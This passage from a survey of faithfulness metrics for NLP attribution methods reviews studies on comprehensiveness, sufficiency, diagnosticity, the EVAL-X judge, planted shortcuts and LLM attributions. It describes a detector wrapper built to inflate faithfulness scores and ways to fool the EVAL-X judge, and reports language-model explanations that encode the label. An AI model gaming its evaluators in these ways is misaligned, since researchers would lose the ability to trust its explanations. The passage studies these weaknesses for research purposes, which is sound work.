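Beam search raises the scores by changing the explanation. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) kept the explanations the same and raised the scores by changing how the model responds to masked text (*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*).

They reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores. If the model gives its predicted class a probability of $c$ on the intact text, comprehensiveness can be at most $c$ and sufficiency at most $1-c$, so their sum can be at most 1. This sum is Zhou and Shah's $\Delta$ computed at a single cut-off.

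The method relies on a second BERT model, the detector, which learns to recognise what kind of text it has received:

1. Compute a rationale for every training text by taking the top 10% of its tokens.
2. Train the detector on the intact texts, the rationales alone, and the texts with the rationale removed. For the last two, it must also identify the class that the original model predicted. With two classes, this makes five cases.
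3. Put the detector in front of the original model. If it reports an intact text, return the original model's output.
4. If it reports a rationale for class $y$, return a probability of 1 for $y$. If it reports a text from which a rationale for $y$ is missing, return 0 for $y$ and 1 for another class.

Hsia and colleagues illustrate this with the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." A model gives it a 0.7 probability of being positive. The rationale is "like acting is great." and the remainder is "I this movie. The". If the original model gives 0.8 for the rationale and 0.4 for the remainder, sufficiency is 0.1 and comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper returns 1.0 and 0.0 instead, which raises sufficiency to 0.3 and comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest values possible for this review.

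The table gives each score before and after adding the wrapper, and the detector's accuracy over all its cases.

| Dataset | Attribution | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (reversed) | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Attention | 0.13 → 0.61 | −0.15 → −0.08 | 78.6% |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.15 → 0.61 | −0.12 → −0.10 | 77.5% |
| | LIME | 0.16 → 0.66 | −0.15 → 0.14 | 88.9% |
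| | Random | 0.05 → 0.65 | −0.21 → −0.15 | 78.6% |
| BoolQ | Attention | 0.05 → 0.59 | −0.01 → 0.16 | 91.8% |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.25 | 99.3% |
| | LIME | 0.09 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.26 | 99.8% |
| | Random | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 | 92.2% |
| Movie Reviews | Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 | 93.3% |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 | 91.2% |
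| | LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 | 93.7% |

The classification F1 scores did not change on any of these datasets, and they fell by at most 1.5 points on MultiRC and FEVER. Hsia and colleagues report that the detector recognised 99% of real texts on average. It was less reliable at telling the masked cases apart, which is why the faithfulness scores are usually below their maximum.

On Evidence Inference, random words score 0.65 on comprehensiveness with the wrapper, while LIME scores 0.16 without it. The wrapper does not make the random words more informative. With it, all four attributions score between 0.61 and 0.66, so the metric hardly distinguishes them, and attention scores slightly below random choice.

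Some of the published figures look like copying errors. The row for random words on Movie Reviews, which the table above omits, is identical to BoolQ's. It lists a sufficiency of 0.12, but the model's average confidence on intact reviews was about 0.99, which allows at most 0.01. The FEVER rows for attention and integrated gradients also repeat those for Evidence Inference. The remaining FEVER scores rise to 0.91 with the wrapper and the remaining Evidence Inference scores to about 0.65, so the repeated value of 0.61 probably belongs to Evidence Inference. The gains still appear to be large, but their exact sizes are less certain.

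### Deliberate and accidental inflation

The wrapper affects the second term of the earlier equation, the change from a natural replacement to the deleted text. As long as the detector classifies natural replacements as real texts, the original model handles them as before and the first term stays the same. The whole rise from 0.13 to 0.61 then comes from the second term.

Someone defending the use of unusual inputs could correctly reply that the wrapped system is a different model and that its higher score reflects a stronger response to deletion. But the original model still makes the prediction for almost every real text, and the explanation of that prediction is the same. If faithfulness concerns how the model reached its prediction on the intact text, the score has more than quadrupled without any change in faithfulness.

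Hsia and colleagues did not show that ordinary models inflate their scores, and their experiments give no reason to think that attention's original score of 0.13 on Evidence Inference was too high. Their detector was trained on thousands of labelled examples of masked text. Ordinary training does not reward a classifier for distinguishing masked texts from intact ones, let alone for assigning them a probability of 0 or 1. An ordinary model may still respond oddly to deletions, as the fragments from input reduction suggest, but nothing in its training pushes those responses toward raising an attribution's score.

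Hsia and colleagues note that the detector might fail if an attribution method produced masked texts that looked like real ones. They also removed a fixed 10% of the tokens, whereas ERASER averages its scores over five fractions. A detector could probably learn all five, but they did not try this.

How much the result matters depends on who controls the model. On a public leaderboard where researchers submit their own models, a wrapper could win outright. Someone who compares several attributions of one fixed classifier doesn't have that problem, but still has the ordinary out-of-distribution one. A researcher who trains a model to have high comprehensiveness, or picks the best-scoring of many models, could unintentionally end up with one that behaves unusually on masked text, but Hsia and colleagues did not test this.

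They conclude that the metrics are unsuitable as benchmarks, because efforts to raise scores on a good benchmark should bring real progress, as efforts to lower error rates on ImageNet did. This standard is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a measurement can be useful even if it can be gamed. Other explanation tests have similar loopholes. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proves that a model can get a perfect score on a test of self-written explanations by repeating its whole input.

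### A separate judge and how to fool it

If the problem is how a model responds to masked text, one remedy is to use another model for the evaluation. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proposed this for models like the encoder-decoder pairs in ERASER, in which a selector picks part of the input and a predictor classifies from that part alone. When the two are trained together, the selector can encode the label in its choice of text, for example by selecting a comma for every negative review.

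This can happen unintentionally. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises each selected feature, then the best solution selects at most one feature per input. The position of that feature is enough to signal the class. They found this kind of encoding in L2X, a published method, on the MNIST handwritten digits. L2X selected one pixel per image, and its predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits.

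Their judge, EVAL-X, is a classifier $q$ that trains on randomly masked inputs to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x,r))\big]$$

Here $r$ keeps or hides each feature with equal probability, and $m(x,r)$ is the input with the hidden features masked. The masks are random, so their pattern contains no clue to the label and EVAL-X cannot learn the selector's code. A retrained model in ROAR can learn it, because it trains on the selector's own masks. To evaluate an explanation, one compares EVAL-X's accuracy on only the selected features with the original system's accuracy. For L2X, accuracy dropped from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to guessing among ten digits. For REAL-X, a method by Jethani and colleagues whose predictor also trains on random masks, it dropped only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

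EVAL-X's training is like the counterfactual training of Hase and colleagues, but it does not involve the model under study. EVAL-X can therefore be used to test whether the selected features support the label, but not whether the model used them. It also has its own out-of-distribution problem. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the random masks used in training nearly always keep between 350 and 434 of them, so an image with only one pixel kept is far from anything in the training data. A ten-word extract from a long review would be just as unusual.

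Jethani and colleagues tested EVAL-X on images and artificial data. Hsia and colleagues applied it to the film reviews in ERASER and found two ways to raise its scores without better explanations. Both methods start from the predicted label and ignore how the classifier arrived at it.

The first counts how often each token occurs in the training texts of each class. For a new review, it outputs the tokens that are most typical of the predicted class relative to the other. The original classifier was 92.5% accurate. EVAL-X reached the following accuracy from these tokens:

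| Tokens shown | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X accuracy | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 91.7% | 92.4% |

Jethani and colleagues described a sharp drop in accuracy as the sign of encoding, and Hsia and colleagues later set the threshold at 10%. By that rule, EVAL-X detects the encoding with one or five tokens but not with ten or more.

The second attack queries the judge, EVAL-X, to choose words. Someone with access to EVAL-X can try the words of a review until one alone makes it predict the desired label, so a single word is enough for a perfect match. For the case without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four copies of EVAL-X with different random seeds and used their majority vote to choose words. The real EVAL-X was then 80.0% accurate from ten tokens, which is low enough to raise suspicion, but 91.0% accurate from 100.

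One can defend EVAL-X against the first attack. Words typical of negative reviews are evidence for a negative label, so a judge that measures only whether the words support the label should accept them. But they still don't explain the classifier. If two classifiers gave the same labels, but one relied on "routine" and the other on "effort", the method would produce identical explanations for both.

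Puli and colleagues clarify the dispute by defining encoding. An explanation encodes if knowing which words it selected reveals more about the label than the words themselves do. Their example is the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." An explainer could read "not great", conclude that the review is negative, and then select "terrible", which describes the day. Across all reviews, "terrible" is the stronger sign of a negative label, so EVAL-X would score it higher than "not great".

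They prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. This guarantee usually fails when explanations have to be short, as their three-feature example shows. There, $c$ decides whether the label follows $a$ or $b$, which it does in 90% of cases, and the explanation shows only whichever of the two matters. EVAL-X doesn't know why it received $a$, so it gives the matching label a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. That label is correct 90% of the time, which gives an average log-probability of

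$$0.9\ln 0.7 + 0.1\ln 0.3 \approx -0.44$$

An explanation that always shows $c$ encodes nothing, but $c$ alone does not help predict the label, so the explanation scores $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. EVAL-X therefore ranks the encoding explanation higher. Showing all three features would score about −0.33, but explanations are limited to one feature.

Puli and colleagues propose a score called STRIPE-X, which also accounts for how much the choice of words reveals about the label beyond the words themselves. They prove that it ranks every explanation that doesn't encode the label above every one that does. They then applied it to explanations that a large language model had written for the sentiment of film reviews, and found that these encoded the label too, although nobody had designed them to fool a metric.

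## Testing the metrics against explanations known to be better or worse

If researchers knew which of two explanations was more faithful, they could check whether a metric gives that one the better score. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, built a test on this idea because existing metrics contradicted each other. For the review sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", sufficiency ranked leave-one-out's explanation first of four and LIME's last. Another metric, the share of words that must be removed before the predicted class changes, ranked LIME's first and leave-one-out's last. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

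### Real attributions against random scores

The test measures diagnosticity, the probability that a metric $F$ prefers the more faithful of two explanations $u$ and $v$:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that the metric gives $u$ the better score.

Nobody can be certain which of two explanations of a neural network is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues use pairs in which one very probably is. The better explanation comes from an attribution method, and the worse one gives each word a random score between 0 and 1. They argue that an attribution method, unlike random scores, at least draws on the model's behaviour.

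The remaining uncertainty has a limited effect. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the attribution is not more faithful than the random scores, and let $W$ be the probability that the metric prefers it anyway in those cases. The share of all pairs in which the metric prefers the attribution is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)D + \varepsilon W = D + \varepsilon(W - D)$$

Both $W$ and $D$ lie between 0 and 1, so this share differs from $D$ by at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and a metric rates the attribution as more faithful in 75% of pairs, its diagnosticity is between 70% and 80%.

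Chan and colleagues presume that $\varepsilon$ is small but do not measure it. It may not always be small, since Hooker and colleagues found image attributions that did worse than random removal. The bound also covers only pairs of this kind. A metric that reliably ranks LIME above random scores can still rank LIME and integrated gradients in the wrong order, and researchers usually face the second sort of comparison.

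They trained BERT and a convolutional network on film reviews from SST and IMDB and on news texts from AG News. For each combination of model and dataset, they drew 8,000 pairs, each time picking a text and one of six attribution methods at random: LIME, leave-one-out, and two versions each of gradients and integrated gradients. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| Metric | What it measures | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Runs of the model per text |
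|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Drop after removing the top words | 76.69% | 75.53% | 5.0 |
| Sufficiency | Drop after keeping only the top words | 73.60% | 75.14% | 5.0 |
| Monotonicity | Correlation between word scores and the probability as words are added, least important first | 73.34% | 74.87% | 87.1 |
| Correlation | Correlation between word scores and the drops that removing words causes | 66.91% | 70.97% | 87.1 |
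| Decision flip, fraction | Share of words to remove before the class changes | 67.62% | 64.04% | 39.4 |
| Decision flip, top word | Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.07% | 10.47% | 1.0 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had the highest averages for both models and need five runs per text. Chan and colleagues recommend always using them. Monotonicity does nearly as well but needs one run for every word. For BERT, its average is only 0.26 points below that of sufficiency, which is about the size of the sampling error. It also scored higher than comprehensiveness in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so the main advantage of the two ERASER scores over monotonicity is that they need fewer runs.

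The metric in the last row scores low mostly because of ties, which diagnosticity counts as failures. With recent attribution methods, removing the top word changes the predicted class in at most 14% of cases, so the metric gives both explanations the same score in most pairs. A value of 8% doesn't mean that the metric preferred the random scores in the other 92% of pairs.

### Can random scores expose the artefact?

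A metric can have high diagnosticity and still suffer from the out-of-distribution problem. In the invented example of the review that ends in "mostly routine effort", attribution A put "routine" first and attribution B put "effort" first. Deletion scored B higher, although "routine" mattered far more with natural replacements. Suppose that a random explanation puts "an" first, and that deleting "an" lowers the probability by 0.02, far less than deleting "routine" or "effort". Comprehensiveness then scores both A and B above the random explanation, so its diagnosticity on these two pairs is perfect, even though it still ranks B above A.

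Diagnosticity can reveal erratic distortion caused by unusual inputs. If these inputs pushed the probability up or down erratically, random explanations would often beat real ones by luck, and diagnosticity would fall towards one half. A value of 77% is therefore evidence against erratic distortion large enough to hide the difference between real and random explanations. But if unusual inputs regularly favour real attributions over random scores, they raise diagnosticity.

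LIME and leave-one-out, which rely on deletions as the metrics do, supply about a third of the better explanations in the test. If leave-one-out ranks "effort" first only because the classifier overreacts when the word is deleted, and comprehensiveness rewards that ranking, the test will still count this as a success. The test could also miss deliberate inflation of the scores if a wrapper detected the rationales of real attributions but not random ones.

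Chan and colleagues suggest repeating the test on models that people can read directly, such as linear regression, whose coefficients supply a correct explanation. This would remove the doubt about which explanation is better, but it would not help with the out-of-distribution problem, because a linear model responds to a change in one feature the same way on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### A metric that is itself an attribution

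Deleting a group of words and recording the drop measures the group's importance, so a deletion test is itself an attribution method. For a single word, it is exactly leave-one-out. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that a deletion test measures how well one attribution agrees with another whose faithfulness nobody has shown.

They illustrate this with three attributions of a BERT classifier trained on SST-2. Leave-one-out scores a word by deleting it, and Marg by replacing it with words that a language model considers likely. HEDGE scores a span of text by replacing everything else with padding tokens, which normally fill up short inputs. Ju and colleagues scored all three with tests that altered 20% of the words in different ways. Higher scores are better in every column.

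| Attribution | Delete the top words | Replace the top words | Pad the least important words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each of the three attribution methods ranks first on the test that alters the text in the way most similar to its own. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers can make any of the three win by choosing the test, and that nobody should use such tests to rank attribution methods.

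The table supports a weaker conclusion. HEDGE was last in both tests that altered the most important words. It came first only when the test altered the least important ones, which is closer to measuring sufficiency. Marg's lead over leave-one-out is also small when words are replaced. The circularity objection is strongest when a test removes a single word. Leave-one-out never removes two words together, so its scores could fail to predict what happens when a fifth of the text is missing. Even so, a lead that disappears with another replacement function is poor evidence of faithfulness.

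### Hiding part of each embedding

Some researchers have used diagnosticity to argue for new metrics. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) criticize ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which they call hard metrics, because removing whole words can take the text out of distribution and because the metrics ignore differences in importance within a rationale. For example, two attributions with "like" and "movie" as their top two words receive the same score for that rationale even if they rank the two in opposite orders.

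Their soft metrics hide a random part of every token's embedding. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$ and $a_i$ its attribution score, between 0 and 1. The altered embedding is

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

where $e_i$ is a vector of random zeros and ones, $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and $q_i$ is the probability that an entry survives. For soft sufficiency $q_i = a_i$, so important tokens keep most of their entries. For soft comprehensiveness $q_i = 1 - a_i$, so they lose most of them. A BERT embedding has 768 entries. If "routine" has a score of 0.75, about 576 of its entries survive in the sufficiency test and about 192 in the comprehensiveness test.

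Zhao and Aletras then apply Carton's normalisation. If $X$ is the original text, $X'$ the altered text and $\hat{y}$ the predicted class, the two scores simplify to

$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\max(0,\; p(\hat{y}|X) - p(\hat{y}|X'))}{\text{NullDiff}}, \qquad \text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\; p(\hat{y}|X) - p(\hat{y}|X'))}{\text{NullDiff}}$$

where NullDiff is the drop from the full text to an all-zero input. Higher is better for both. (Later work on large language models corrects these definitions.)

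The soft metrics need no cut-off, but they depend on the size of the attribution scores as well as their order. Suppose one attribution gives three words scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The words' relative importance is the same in both, but soft comprehensiveness hides twice as much of the text for the first.

It is also unclear how closely the altered texts resemble the model's training data. Zhao and Aletras describe their procedure as a special case of dropout, a training technique that sets random entries to zero, so a model may have been trained on mildly damaged embeddings. But they don't test whether the altered texts are in distribution. The procedure can also alter every word in the text, while ordinary deletion leaves the remaining words intact.

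### Values below one half

Zhao and Aletras measured diagnosticity on four datasets with five attributions. Two were based on attention, and the others were input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a neutral input. They used every combination of text and attribution, not a sample.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: hard → soft | Sufficiency: hard → soft |
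|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.409 → 0.431 | 0.384 → 0.467 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.315 → 0.628 | 0.344 → 0.560 |
| AG News | 0.416 → 0.649 | 0.385 → 0.294 |
| MultiRC | 0.434 → 0.406 | 0.282 → 0.527 |
| Average | 0.394 → 0.529 | 0.349 → 0.462 |

On average, soft comprehensiveness beat the hard version by 0.529 to 0.394, and soft sufficiency did so by 0.462 to 0.349. The exceptions are comprehensiveness on MultiRC and sufficiency on AG News. (The text of the paper swaps the two datasets, but its tables agree with each other.)

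Choosing at random would score 0.5. Both hard metrics score below that on every dataset, and soft sufficiency scores below it on average. Taken literally, these results mean that the metrics rate a real attribution above random scores less than half the time.

Zhao and Aletras explain some of these failures by the words that attributions select. In a medical abstract about the blood pressure drug aliskiren, DeepLift's top 20% of tokens included many repetitions of "aliskiren", "from" and "in". A random 20% was more varied, and removing it had a slightly larger effect (a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.853, against 0.813 for DeepLift). In a news report, integrated gradients gave nearly equal scores to all tokens, so its top 20% did about as well as a random 20% (0.186 against 0.194). Zhao and Aletras suspect that unusual inputs also contribute to the failures, at least for the long texts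 of MultiRC and Evidence Inference.

Ties could explain part of the low values. Following Carton and colleagues, Zhao and Aletras set negative drops to zero. If deleting either of the two rationales makes the model more confident, both score zero on comprehensiveness, and diagnosticity counts the tie as a failure. The soft metrics may produce fewer ties, which would raise their diagnosticity even if they were no better at recognising faithful explanations. If 27% of the comparisons with hard comprehensiveness were ties, settling them by coin toss would raise its diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529. For sufficiency, ties in 23% of the comparisons would be enough to account for the improvement. Without a count of ties, the improvement is hard to interpret.

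The results also differ from those of Chan and colleagues, who found a diagnosticity of 75% for comprehensiveness and 71% for sufficiency on SST with BERT. Zhao and Aletras found 41% and 38%. Normalisation alone cannot explain the gap, because dividing two scores for the same text by the same number doesn't change their order. The choice of attributions cannot fully explain it either. Even if LIME and leave-one-out had beaten random scores every time in the earlier test, the gradient-based attributions would have had to win about 63% of their comparisons on comprehensiveness to bring the average up to 75%. In the later test, input times gradient won 39% and integrated gradients 54%. Ties from zeroed drops could plausibly explain the rest of the gap, as could differences in how the two experiments removed words.

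We can't tell from low diagnosticity alone whether the metric or the attribution is poor. Zhao and Aletras use diagnosticity to compare metrics, but they also call DeepLift the most faithful attribution according to soft comprehensiveness because it had the highest diagnosticity under that metric (0.561). These readings conflict, because if DeepLift really is more faithful than the others, part of the variation in diagnosticity comes from the attributions.

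### Planted shortcuts

A firmer test needs a model whose evidence researchers know in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created such models by planting artificial clues in the training data:

1. Add new tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", to the model's vocabulary. None of the original texts contains them.
2. Copy some of the texts, insert the new tokens at random positions, and label each copy by a fixed rule. Add the copies to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger.
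3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both models on texts that all contain planted tokens. The first should be right almost every time, and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Compute attributions for the first model and check whether the planted tokens have the highest scores.

One of three rules determines the label. In the simplest, the label depends only on whether "#0" or "#1" is in the text. In the second, these tokens determine the label only if a third planted token is also in the text. In the last, both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

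Across the nine combinations of rule and dataset, BERT reached at least 99.7% accuracy on the planted texts and a bidirectional LSTM at least 99.8%. Models trained on the original data reached 50%. Only the planted tokens could predict the label, so the models trained on the planted texts relied on them.

The table gives precision, the share of the planted tokens that an attribution ranks at the top, averaged over SST-2, IMDB and Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity. Bastings and colleagues looked for two tokens when a rule had two or more, so 0.50 on those rules can mean that an attribution usually found one of the two. "Gradient" means the length of the gradient vector.

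| Attribution | BERT: one token / in context / ordered pair | LSTM: one token / in context / ordered pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.99 / 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.77 / 0.51 / 0.53 |
| Input × gradient | 0.43 / 0.45 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.60 / 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 / 0.57 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 0.78 / 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 / 0.75 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.78 / 0.77 |

The gradient was clearly the best attribution for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. How the attribution was computed mattered as much as the choice of method. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the entries of BERT's gradient vector instead of taking its length, precision for the single-token rule dropped from 0.99 to 0.41. Each result comes from a single trained model, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

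Recursive ROAR, which retrains a model after each round of masking, had given partly similar results. It also ranked the gradient above input times gradient for a pretrained Transformer and below it for a recurrent network on film reviews. But it ranked integrated gradients above the gradient for RoBERTa on SST and IMDB, whereas the gradient did much better than integrated gradients for BERT in the test with planted tokens.

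LIME provides unusually direct evidence about replacement functions because the correct answer is known. On SST-2 with the context rule, its precision was 0.88 when it replaced words with the unknown-word token, but 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning had included the unknown-word token but not the mask token. Deleting words did worse on average than either. An unfamiliar replacement can thus make an attribution less accurate, but with the ordered pair on SST-2, the unknown-word and mask tokens gave almost equal precision (0.77 and 0.78).

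Planted clues may not behave like natural ones. The new tokens did not appear in pretraining, and they determine the label perfectly, whereas "mostly" and "routine" are each only weak evidence. An attribution method could therefore find "#0" every time but miss evidence spread over several ordinary words. Bastings and colleagues also worried that a model might recognise the altered texts as a separate kind of input and process them differently. For the rules with several tokens, though not for the single-token rule, they therefore put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that its presence alone did not mark a text as altered.

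The experiment tests attributions, but researchers could also use it to test metrics, by checking whether comprehensiveness is higher for the planted tokens than for other words. This would be an easy test, because deleting "#0" turns the text back into an ordinary review. Comprehensiveness could pass it and still give misleading scores on natural reviews, where deleting "effort" leaves a broken sentence. The test would be harder for sufficiency, since a text containing only "#0" is unlike anything in the training data.

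*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses the opposite set-up, in which the model should have learned no connection between the class and any word or position. An attribution that still favours particular words or positions should score badly on faithfulness. The paper uses this to check comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but predicts that unfaithful attributions will be hard to detect when the model relies on no specific signal.

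### The same sentence in two languages

Comparing a text with its translation also avoids deletions. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) use Jacovi and Goldberg's principle that a method is unfaithful if it explains similar inputs with similar outputs in different ways. They give a multilingual model the same sentence pair in English and in Bulgarian, German, Spanish or French. A separate program matches the words between the two languages. For example, it matches "8pm" to the German "20 Uhr", and they add up the scores of the two German words. They then compute the rank correlation between the English scores and the matched scores.

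Zaman and Belinkov compared 13 versions of eight attribution methods on the task of deciding whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. The table shows a selection. They computed these attributions from the model's loss, the error that training minimises. "Length" means they reduced each word's vector to the vector's length.

| Attribution | Correlation between languages | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
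|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient, length | 0.721 | 0.298 | 0.268 |
| Layer activation, length | 0.697 | 0.311 | 0.321 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.564 | 0.316 | 0.280 |
| Shapley values | 0.274 | 0.311 | 0.259 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.205 | 0.308 | 0.266 |
| LIME | 0.068 | 0.303 | 0.296 |

Zaman and Belinkov draw two conclusions about deletion metrics. The first is that the metrics barely distinguish between attributions. The standard deviation across methods was 0.25 for the correlations but only 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. Zaman and Belinkov blame noise from out-of-distribution inputs. But these quantities are on different scales, and a small spread does not by itself indicate noise.

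Their second conclusion is that unusual inputs give an unfair advantage to attribution methods that also alter the text. The figures in the table support this. Shapley values, leave-one-out and LIME ranked 8th, 10th and 12th of the 13 by correlation, but 2nd, 4th and 6th by comprehensiveness. When Zaman and Belinkov instead computed the attributions from the score of the predicted class, only LIME moved up. The advantage may be real, but it depends on which score the attributions are computed from, and that choice has little to do with how unusual the inputs are.

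The correlation is not a reliable standard of faithfulness either. Layer activation measures how strongly part of the network responds to each word, regardless of the class, yet it ranked second. A method can be consistent between languages just because it gives high scores to the same kinds of word in each. Jacovi and Goldberg's principle implies that inconsistent methods are unfaithful, but not that consistent ones are faithful. Ju and colleagues question even the first claim, because a network may process two similar inputs differently, and faithful attributions would then differ too.

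Translations don't completely avoid the out-of-distribution problem. Zaman and Belinkov argue that translations occur naturally and belong to the models' training distribution. This is true of the multilingual pretraining, but Zaman and Belinkov fine-tuned the models on English data only. By the definition of Hase and colleagues, a German sentence pair is out of distribution for such models, even though it reads well.

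### From token scores to written explanations

Language models can also explain their answers in words. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, adapt diagnosticity to such explanations. Random text would not make sense as an explanation, so they create the less faithful explanation by editing what the model knows. In their example, they edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. For the first copy, a good metric should therefore score the explanation about Berlin higher than the one about London.

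They tested seven metrics on four tasks with two language models. Only one metric had a diagnosticity above 0.5 on every task with both models, and the difference from 0.5 was statistically significant in only five of those eight cases. That metric rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. Metrics that give only a yes-or-no result often scored close to zero, which supports the view that ties can produce very low diagnosticity. For example, one metric replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and checks whether the answer changes. On fact-checking questions, its diagnosticity was 0.008 as a yes-or-no test, but 0.824 when it measured the change in the answer's probability.

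Unusual inputs remain a problem for written explanations. Another metric, which cuts the reasoning short, scored 0.752 with one model but 0.416 with the other on the same task. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that the models were partly reacting to unfinished sentences. The edits also did not always succeed. On an analogy task, the edited model assigned the supposedly faithful explanation the higher probability in fewer than half of the pairs, so it is doubtful that this explanation was really the better one.

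The method still has an advantage over random scores, because both explanations are plausible and only the model determines which is more faithful. Researchers could test deletion metrics for token attributions similarly, by training one newsgroup classifier to rely on "Posting" and another to rely on "Host", then checking whether comprehensiveness is higher for the word each classifier relies on. If it were higher for "Posting" in both cases, it would reflect something other than the evidence each classifier uses.

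## Large language models: rewriting or partly hiding words

The classifiers in the earlier experiments chose one label from a short list. Large language models such as Llama and Gemma generate text one token at a time, predicting each token from all the tokens before it. Researchers still explain these models by scoring the parts of the prompt and check the scores by altering the prompt and running the model again, but every step of that check is harder with generated text.

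A language model chooses each token from its whole vocabulary, so the evaluator must first decide which outputs to measure. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compare only the model's preferred label (the target) and the runner-up (the foil). Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measure how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens change. In a long answer, later sentences depend on what the model has already written as well as on the prompt.

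Evaluators also have fewer ways to make altered prompts in-distribution for the model. Next-token pretraining doesn't hide words in the middle of a text, so these models often have no mask token. Edin and colleagues had to use end-of-text markers in GPT-2 instead, with doubtful results. Few evaluators have the resources to retrain a model with billions of parameters at every masking level, as Recursive ROAR requires.

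A large model may also have memorised facts that the prompt supplies. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, give an example from MorehopQA, a set of multi-step questions. The model must identify the director of a 2004 film in which Kam Heskin plays Paige Morgan, then count the letters in the director's first name, leaving out the first and last. One sentence of the prompt names the director, Martha Coolidge. A model that memorised this fact in pretraining could still answer correctly after that sentence is deleted, even if it relied on the sentence when it was there. The sentence's comprehensiveness would then be near zero. Redundant words in a review cause the same problem, but an evaluator can delete those too, while changing the prompt can't remove what the model has memorised.

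### Replacing a word with likely alternatives

One way to avoid gaps is to fill them with plausible words. Kim, Yi and colleagues proposed this in *Interpretation of NLP Models through Input Marginalization* (2020), which Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite as an alternative to retraining. A language model such as BERT suggests words for the position of the word under test, and the classifier's outputs for these words count in proportion to their likelihood. Let $q(w)$ be the probability that the language model gives to word $w$ at position $i$, and let $x_{i \to w}$ be the text with $w$ in that position. In terms of probabilities, the importance of the original word is

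$$f(x) - \sum_w q(w)\, f(x_{i \to w})$$

The sum includes the original word $x_i$ itself, which contributes no change. If $\bar f$ is the average output over all the other words, weighted by their likelihood, the score equals

$$\big(1 - q(x_i)\big)\,\big(f(x) - \bar f\,\big)$$

The factor $1-q(x_i)$ lowers the score of predictable words. Suppose a classifier gives the review that ends in "mostly routine effort" a probability of 0.90 for the negative class, and replacing "routine" with other words lowers this to 0.56 on average (both figures are invented). If the language model assigns "routine" a probability of 0.5, the word's score is 0.17, half of the 0.34 drop. If it assigns 0.99, the score is 0.0034, although the classifier relies on the word just as much.

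This is the weakness described earlier with "Posting" and "Host", and it means a better language model can make an important word look less important. Natural text does not guarantee a mild effect either, since Hase and colleagues found that filling gaps this way reduced accuracy more than masking did.

### An editor that aims for another label

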